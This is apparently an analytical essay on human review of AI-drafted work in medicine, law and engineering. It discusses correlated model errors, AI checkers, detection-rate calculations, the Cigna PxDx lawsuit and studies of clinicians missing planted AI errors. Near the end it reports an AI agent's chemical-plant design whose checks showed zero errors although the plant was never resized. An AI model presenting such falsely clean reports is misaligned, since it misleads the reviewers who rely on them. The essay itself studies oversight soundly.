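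An update can also make a system worse at one task while improving it overall. GPT-6.2 Sol did better than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index but scored 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A reviewer who relied on the earlier model's thoroughness would have had trouble noticing the omissions. Firms can limit this problem by staying on one version until they have tested the next, if the vendor allows it.

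Juniors also learn from correction and usually make fewer of the same mistakes in later work. An AI system generally keeps making them until someone changes its instructions or its developer retrains it, so the reviewer may have to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

### One flaw in every case and every firm

Among ten doctors who renew prescriptions, one may habitually forget to ask about kidney tests. If an AI system's questionnaire leaves them out, no patient at any clinic that uses the system is asked about them. Switching to another of these clinics doesn't help the patient, and the clinics can't find the omission by comparing notes with each other.

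Using different AI systems protects against errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the agreement was justified. But an applicant whom one model misjudged had less chance of a fairer assessment at another firm.

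Repetition does give more people a chance to notice the flaw. If 40 clinics use the faulty questionnaire and the reviewer at each has a 10 per cent chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^40, or about 99 per cent. That reviewer then needs a way to report it to someone who can fix the system for every clinic. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers miss the flaw for unrelated reasons. If they all miss it because none of them can see the kidney tests, having more reviewers does not make it more likely to be found.

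### What is easier with an AI system

Before using an AI system, a firm can test it on far more questions than it could set a trainee before their first day at work. Manrique and colleagues collected 11,055 written answers from their 15 models. A law firm or clinic can run a smaller test on old files. If it tries 300 files and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the system's true error rate is below 1 per cent, because a system that made errors in 1 per cent of files would get through all 300 without an error only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300).

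This holds only if the new files resemble the old ones and the people marking the test know the right answers. Good tests are also hard to write. The Colombian team edited 93 per cent of its questions before approving them, and still let through an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The best model got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. A firm that tested only with multiple-choice questions would greatly overestimate how well a system could draft advice.

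A supervisor can also rerun a case with one fact changed. If the system recommends renewing lisinopril and gives normal kidney function as a reason, the doctor can enter an abnormal kidney test result and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably had little effect on the recommendation. This check is less useful with a trainee, who would remember the first version and guess what the doctor was testing.

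Some tests can catch a model's errors without an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put opposite statements to a model separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that rejects the true statement and accepts the false one is consistent, so it passes.

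Another advantage of supervising an AI system is that a computer can record everything it reads and writes, while nobody knows everything a trainee looked at. Someone has to set up the logging properly, though. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) audited the records of 900 AI review sessions and found that 360 contained no raw output from the model. Song discarded one set because nobody could confirm that its findings were the model's unedited output.

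Finally, developers can correct an AI system everywhere at once. When Utah decided that Doctronic's system should no longer renew flecainide, the company only had to change one drug list. Telling hundreds of doctors would have taken longer, and some would have forgotten. A bad correction spreads just as fast, so the firm needs to repeat its tests after each change.

### A second AI system as checker

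Because professional reviewers are expensive, a firm may want a second AI system to check the first one's drafts. This helps less if the two systems make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong options would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This distorted the results when one model graded another, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

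Agreement was even closer in the Colombian study, where models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, which was worse than the best model alone. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of them. Some wrong options are tempting, and human experts might have chosen them too. Whatever the cause, these shared errors are a problem for a firm that relies on a vote among AI systems.

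A small example shows how shared errors weaken a second check. Suppose two AI systems separately examine 1,000 false statements from draft legal documents. One wrongly accepts 100 of them and the other wrongly accepts 50. If p₁ and p₂ are these error rates (0.10 and 0.05) and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of false statements that both systems accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

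Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation by training simple classifiers on models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Putting those values into the formula gives the following results.

| How the errors are related | False statements that both systems accept |
|---|---|
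| Independent (ρ = 0) | 5 |
| Different families (ρ = 0.26) | 22 |
| Same family (ρ = 0.36) | 29 |
| The better system's errors are all shared | 50 |

With typical pairs of models, a firm that assumed independence would expect five false statements to get through but would get 20 to 30. The second system still helps, because even in the worst case it stops half of the 100 false statements that the weaker system would have let through.

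Buying the checker from a different company made little difference in the tests that Gorbett and colleagues ran on 15 models. With the same kind of classifier, both models in a pair accepted a false statement 9.8 per cent of the time when they came from one family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a firm would do better to look for an accurate checker than for one from a different maker. Adding more checkers also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

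Song tested AI review on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models. The improvement may therefore have come from having a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original. Even the mixed pair missed more than four errors in ten, though the experiment was small and did not involve medical or legal work.

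A check that doesn't rely on a language model is often better than one that does. A case-law database can show whether a citation exists, and conventional structural software can recalculate the forces in a truss. Neither is prone to inventing things, as language models are. A firm can also run an AI checker, but the human reviewer may read less carefully once a machine has approved the draft. None of these checks can supply a fact that is missing from the file, such as the lisinopril patient's kidney test.

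## What a reviewer can check in the time available

The doctor reviewing the lisinopril renewal could have learned about the kidney test by calling the patient's own clinic. The call might take ten minutes, and a doctor with 60 renewals to approve in an afternoon can't make one for each. So the share of errors a reviewer finds depends on how much work each one takes to find, as well as on how careful the reviewer is.

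### Sorting errors by the work it takes to find them

Anyone who reads the draft can see some of its errors, but a reviewer will find others only by opening a source, repeating a calculation, going back to the patient, client or site, or doing the whole job again.

| What it takes to find the error | Medicine | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft | One line says one tablet a day and another says two | A letter gives two dates for the same hearing | A beam is 300 mm deep on the plan and 400 mm deep in the list of parts |
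| Opening a source | The draft lists no allergies, but the patient's chart records one to penicillin | A cited case exists but decided the opposite | The snow load comes from an outdated building code |
| Recalculating | A child of 18 kg needs 270 mg at 15 mg per kg, but the draft gives 720 mg | Interest on £50,000 at 8 per cent a year for 18 months is £6,000, but the claim asks for £8,000 | A connection is strong enough for one walkway but has to hold up two |
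| Going back to the patient, client or site | The patient has started taking ibuprofen from a supermarket, which can harm the kidneys in combination with lisinopril | The client accepted part of the debt in cash and never mentioned it | The column that will support a new floor has rusted |
| Doing the work again | A radiology report leaves out a small tumour that is visible on the scan | A search of 40,000 documents missed the email that loses the case | The designer never considered the stage of construction when the main span stands alone |

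The rows are ordered roughly from the quickest check to the slowest. Recalculating a child's dose takes seconds, while reading a long judgment to see what it decided can take an hour. A reviewer who only reads the draft, however carefully, will find errors of the kind in the first row but few of the others. Language models write fluently and seldom contradict themselves within a page, so most of their errors are probably of the kinds in the lower rows.

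Reviewers rarely have time to make every check on every case. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced software developers chose "efficient, not perfect" oversight of their AI agents. A doctor with two hours to review 60 renewals might do the same, spending a minute reading each draft and the other hour on ten-minute calls to six patients who take drugs that the kidneys clear and have no recent blood test on file.

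Omissions are harder to find than false statements, because a false statement gives the reviewer something to check. Nothing in the lisinopril draft prompted the doctor to think of the patient's kidneys.

A form can make some omissions visible to a reviewer. If every renewal has a line for the date and result of the last kidney test, a missing test shows up as a blank. This works only for facts that the form's author thought to include, and reviewers tend to stop reading very long forms.

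Omissions, in the last row of the table, are harder to check because no form can list them. Suppose an AI system searches 40,000 documents for a lawsuit and selects 30 as relevant. A lawyer can read all 30 and confirm that each is relevant without learning whether the system missed any among the other 39,970.

### The American test for reviewable software

American medical device law already has a rule that depends on whether a professional can check a computer's advice. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify for the exemption.

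*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, sets out the law's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms and test results. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

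Congress thus accepted something close to the first substitution claim, that a delegate need not be answerable if a professional supervises its work. A developer whose product meets the conditions avoids device regulation, partly because a clinician can check the product's advice.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing or unexpected. The guidance is not binding, so developers may satisfy the law in another way.

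Showing reviewers what information is missing could greatly help them catch omissions. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows whether any expected information is missing from the patient's record. If the renewal system had displayed "kidney function: no result found" next to the lisinopril draft, the doctor would have had a reason to telephone. Like a form, though, the display can list only the facts its developer expected to need.

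According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency adds that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, increases when people must act urgently. It plans to regulate a program that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during a lung transplant, so that staff can respond immediately, but not one that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of the transplant.

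The line between such clear cases is uncertain. The FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington.

The FDA's test also accounts for the urgency of the decision, but not for the doctor's workload. In the kidney-failure example, the agency expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the advice. The test doesn't require a hospital to provide that time or a doctor to use it. A prescription renewal is seldom urgent, but a doctor with hundreds in a queue may have only seconds for each.

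The FDA's test is hard to apply to language models. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a model's stated reasons may not be how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check whether the recommendation agrees with a published guideline, which is probably more useful.

### How many errors pass review

Let p be the delegate's error rate (the share of outputs that contain an error) and d the reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer examines every output and properly corrects each error they find, the share still wrong afterwards is p(1 − d).

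Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 renewals a year, 2 per cent of the drafts contain an error, and the reviewer detects 60 per cent of those errors. The reviewer then finds 120 of the 200 errors and misses 80. Halving the system's error rate would reduce the number missed to 40, and so would raising the detection rate to 80 per cent.

A detection rate of 60 per cent is an average, and it can hide large differences between kinds of error. The 200 errors might divide like this:

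| What it takes to find the error | Errors | Detection rate | Found | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Opening a source | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Going back to the patient | 40 | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| All errors | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |

Telling the clinic's doctors to read more carefully could prevent at most 10 of the 80 errors that pass review. Giving them time to open the records in every case could prevent another 30. The remaining 40 would get through even a perfect review at a desk.

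The formula leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces. A doctor might reject a renewal that the patient needs, or change a dose that was already right. If the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes a share f of the correct outputs, the share that is wrong after review becomes p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. With f at 0.5 per cent, the reviewer adds 49 errors to the 80 they missed. With f above about 1.2 per cent, the reviewer introduces more errors than they remove.

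This problem grows as AI systems improve. If only 20 of the 10,000 drafts were wrong and the doctor found 60 per cent of them, or 12, then spoiling 12 good drafts would cancel the benefit of the review.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the clinic's doctors examine 250 renewals chosen at random and find nothing wrong. The chance of this happening is (1 − pd)^250, because a case produces a finding only if it contains an error and the reviewer notices it. As in the earlier example of 300 old files, setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence. For n cases, it is

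(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d, or roughly 3/(nd).

If Utah's doctors had found no errors in the 250 renewals that complete the pilot's first phase, the system's true error rate would probably be below about 1.2 per cent, assuming the doctors never miss an error. If they catch only 60 per cent of errors, the limit rises to about 2 per cent. Over 10,000 renewals, that would allow up to 200 errors instead of 120.

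For errors the reviewer cannot see, such as those that depend on the missing kidney tests, d is zero and the formula gives no limit.

Checking a sample is also less likely to catch a problem than many managers would guess. Suppose a law firm sends out 1,000 routine letters a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, and a partner checks a random 10 per cent. The chance that those 100 letters include at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If the partner notices 60 per cent of errors, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.994^100, or about 45 per cent. The partner will therefore find no errors in more than half of all months, although on average about ten faulty letters go out each month.

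A policy of checking 10 per cent protects small firms even less. A firm that sends 100 letters a month would check ten, and would find an error about one month in 17. How much a reviewer learns depends on the number of cases examined, so a small firm needs to check a larger share of its work to learn as much as a large one.

Lawyers can also use sampling to look for omissions in a document search. They can read a random 500 of the 39,970 documents that the AI system rejected. If they find no relevant documents, and have overlooked none in the sample, the rejected pile could still contain up to about 240 of them. That would be worrying if one email could lose the case, but acceptable if the lawyers only needed a general picture of what happened.

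### Planted errors

All these calculations need a value for d, which ordinary review records can't supply. A firm can estimate it by taking drafts known to be correct, putting one mistake into each, and mixing them into the reviewer's normal work. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If a doctor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of d is 60 per cent. But 20 is a small number, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. The uncertainty matters more than those figures might suggest. Suppose the same doctor found 120 real errors during the year. The estimated number missed is

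120 × (1 − d)/d,

which is 80 if d is 60 per cent. At the top of the interval it is about 28, and at the bottom about 213. Planting 100 errors and finding 60 would narrow the interval for d to about 50 to 70 per cent, and the number missed to between roughly 50 and 120.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Contradictory instructions are easy to plant, and the doctor in the earlier example finds 90 per cent of them. A clinic that planted nothing else would conclude that its doctor had missed only 13 errors in the year, when the true number was 80. To test for omissions, the clinic would have to do more work, such as putting an alarming blood test in a fictional patient's outside records and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

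A reviewer who suspects a test is likely to look harder than usual. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, the chemist Lavinda (2026) describes something similar with an AI reviewer. Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct laboratory result and five altered versions. Asked in neutral terms to evaluate them, ChatGPT caught three of the five errors. It caught the other two after Lavinda wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong with the results, without saying what. Five errors are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but a clinic that announces its test in advance may well overestimate how many errors its doctors usually catch.

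Lavinda also scored finding an error separately from correcting it. In one case, ChatGPT recognised a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on it. A doctor could similarly notice a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong dose, which would count as a success in p(1 − d). Lavinda included the correct result to see whether the reviewer would invent faults in it. A clinic could likewise include correct drafts to estimate how often its doctors spoil them.

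Planting errors in live medical work is dangerous because the doctor will approve some of them, so the software has to stop those prescription renewals before they reach a pharmacy. Using fictional patients is safest, as long as the doctor can't tell them from real ones.

A firm can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, without planting any, by having two people review the same cases separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests that she catches about 75 per cent of errors. Her 30 would then imply a total of 30/0.75, or 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. This assumes that the two reviewers miss errors for unrelated reasons. If neither can see the kidney tests, the estimate will leave out errors that depend on those tests.

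### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported an extreme case of too little time for review. According to internal records, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is 100 hours in total. Two minutes per request would have taken 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 30 doctors for the two months.

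Cigna keeps a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and treatments it will pay for with each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match the list, a simple program marks it for refusal and sends it to one of the company's doctors to sign. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

The low cost of the tests explains much of the haste. Former executives said that refusing a claim after the normal review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests on the list cost about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them without review. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which was less than a proper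 review of each claim would have cost.

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can hardly find an error that shows up only in the patient's medical record. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, had bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

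Appeals allow review after a decision is issued, but they correct only the refusals that patients challenge. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate and always won, 95 out of 100 wrong refusals would still stand.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a joint court filing in a later lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to decide whether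 some services were medically necessary.

Part of this defence is reasonable. If the only question is whether a diagnosis code is on a list, a computer can answer it and a doctor can confirm the answer quickly. Most of the medical judgement went into writing the list. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and a patient who reads that a doctor found the test unnecessary will assume that someone considered their case.

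Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on three of the six patients' claims, and those three had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not challenge the system. Courthouse News reported that Judge Dale Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to the money.

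Drozd did allow some of the patients to argue that Cigna had breached its duty under federal law to follow their plans, which promised that a doctor would decide what was medically necessary. He rejected the idea that it was enough if "a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so he was not deciding what Cigna's doctors had done.

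Better evidence may come out before the trial, which the court has scheduled for November 2027. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that at the end of October the patients file their request to represent everyone affected by PxDx, and that Cigna respond in January 2027. Another group of patients is bringing a similar case in Connecticut.

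The Californian patients also rely on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to refuse a request for care as not medically necessary. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described the dispute as being over whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California requires. Cigna can answer that a doctor signed every refusal, so the court may have to decide whether signing a refusal is the same as deciding on it.

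California has since made its law more specific. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI or other software refuse care as medically unnecessary. The physician or other qualified professional who decides must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for this, but the reviewer must at least open the clinical history to consider it, and an insurer's computer logs can show whether the reviewer opened it.

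## How often professionals catch AI errors

To measure how often professionals catch AI errors, researchers give them AI advice that contains known errors and count how often they reject it. Most of these experiments have involved doctors, and most have been small. Records of ordinary work are less informative. An insurer's computer logs, for example, can show that a doctor opened a patient's history, but not whether the doctor would have noticed an AI error in the case.

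### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether doctors notice when an AI system starts to fail. The 48 participants classified each of 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

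In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where every recommendation was wrong. They could be right only by rejecting the recommendation, so they caught 58 per cent of the errors. Random guessing would have caught 50 per cent. Some participants classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, and these initial classifications were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the recordings had not become harder.

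Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, though 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. They also became less confident in their own judgement, although their unassisted accuracy had not declined. They apparently never learned the right answers during the task, so they had no easy way to tell whether they or the system had got worse.

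Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the system's. The researchers expected this technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help, but this group was right 52 per cent of the time in the last block, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Participants who formed a view first must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. With 24 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the experiment does not support the idea that forming a view first protects a reviewer.

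By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Forming a view first may therefore help in some tasks, but a clinic would need to test this on its own tasks.

The heart-sound experiment has several limits. Of the 48 participants classed as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Results did not differ with experience, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Participants could not examine a patient, and the system failed much faster and more completely than most real systems would.

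Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether human oversight works: the person and the AI system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block of their study, the system alone was 90 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 81 per cent when participants oversaw it. In the later blocks, when the system was failing, participants did better than the system but worse than they would have done without it.

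### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written cases. The doctors could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half got the suggestions unmodified. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

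Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which suggestions each doctor had received. Doctors who received unmodified suggestions averaged 85 per cent and those who received the errors averaged 73 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). The two groups put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

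Those averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, doctors given bad advice still named the right diagnosis about 62 per cent of the time in the three cases with errors. That figure overstates how well they caught errors, because some never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

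All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them from AI errors, but it may have helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

### The mammography experiment of 2023

The best-known earlier experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, who published it in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

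| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the AI rating was wrong. The experiment didn't use a real AI system, the supposed AI ratings were wrong 30 per cent of the time, far more often than in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. It therefore shows that wrong AI ratings can mislead radiologists, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own radiologists will be misled.

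An AI system can also mislead a reviewer by failing to point something out. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that were visible on the scan but missed by the system, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers can be more likely to miss a problem when they expect the AI to have flagged it.

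Professionals may miss AI errors partly because they tend to defer to advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So a hospital cannot assume that doctors who miss an AI system's mistake would have caught it from a respected colleague.

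Figures from real patients are scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of software that reads heart traces. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians rejected the diagnosis in about three-quarters of cases, a better result than in any of the experiments above. They accepted it in the rest, and 10 per cent of all these cases led to unnecessary drugs. Doctors could look at the trace themselves and examine the patient, and many probably knew that the software made this mistake.

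### Why rare errors get through

A doctor who reviews 60 AI drafts an afternoon has about six errors to find each time if the system is wrong in one draft out of ten, but only about one every eight afternoons if it is wrong in one out of 500. Schlicker and colleagues note that spotting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, which is especially demanding when the system has worked flawlessly until then.

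Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. No experiment with professionals appears to have isolated this effect in the review of AI work. Schlicker and colleagues varied the error rate, but they always used the same order of rates, with mismatched pictures at the end.

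Inattention is only part of the explanation, because a perfectly alert reviewer also has good reason to defer to a reliable system. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time has to choose between two answers, and the doctor and the AI system make mistakes independently. If a is the system's accuracy, the share of their disagreements in which the system is right is

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)).

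| Accuracy of the AI system | Disagreements in which the AI system is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 96% | 86% |
| 99% | 96% |

A doctor who always defers to the 99 per cent accurate system will be right in 96 per cent of disagreements, but will let through every error the system makes. The participants in the heart-sound experiment were in a similar position. They were right about four times in five in the first block and had heard that the system was right 96 per cent of the time. It was reasonable for them to doubt themselves, but they were wrong to keep believing the 96 per cent figure.

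A reviewer with new information has better grounds for overruling an AI system than one who only has a second opinion. For example, a doctor who finds an abnormal kidney test for a patient taking lisinopril has a specific reason to overrule the system, however accurate it usually is.

A more reliable system can still let fewer errors through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a system's error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent and the reviewer's detection rate halves from 60 to 30 per cent, the errors that pass review in 10,000 drafts fall from 80 to 14. But the improvement comes from the system, and the reviewer catches only six errors instead of 120.

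### Lawyers and engineers

No controlled experiment appears to have measured how often practising lawyers or licensed engineers catch AI errors in their own field. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the AI rules and guidelines for New York's courts and found repeated instructions to lawyers to review AI output carefully. But existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, not how likely a lawyer is to notice. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that the courts have substituted training, checklists and review duties for evidence.

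The closest experiment used law students. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment against them, but its staff must first check that the claim meets over a dozen legal requirements, with about four minutes per case. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, but the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

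The assistant reads the case file, which averages 55 pages, and recommends a finding on whether each requirement is met. It quotes the passages it relied on and links to their pages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, allowing up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were about 26 per cent faster and, averaged across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for more than the original claim allowed. Students caught this in 61 per cent of cases without the assistant and 94 per cent with it. Students with the assistant also caught most of its mistakes, although they accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided.

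This result is more realistic in one respect, because the assistant made these mistakes itself, whereas researchers planted the errors that the doctors in Pakistan faced. But the participants were new to the work, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and followed a checklist that the court does not normally use. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have put the unassisted students, who were slower, at a disadvantage.

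Students also let errors through when they draft with AI. For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students six legal assignments. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the finished work contained 11 invented facts when students used OpenAI's o1-preview, three when they used Vincent AI, a legal research tool, and four when they used neither. These counts leave out any invented facts that students removed, so they do not give a detection rate.

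People may become more careful after encountering errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that, among 380 law students surveyed in India, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But they may have found the fabrications because they already checked more, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

There is even less evidence on engineers, and it comes mainly from interviews and demonstrations. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports that the chip designers and software engineers it interviewed were surprisingly unworried about AI inaccuracy. Their industry has other ways to catch mistakes, such as testing and verification, which take up more than half of the effort in chip development and regularly find errors, whether people or AI made them.

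Automated checks can also give false reassurance. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI agent worked on the design of an ammonia plant. After a change to the plant's capacity, the software's checks reported zero errors, although nobody had resized the plant. The demonstration did not test whether engineers would mistake the clean report for proof of a complete design.

### Breast screening and software

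A much larger study suggests that professionals and AI systems can work well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, the system decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them find cancers.

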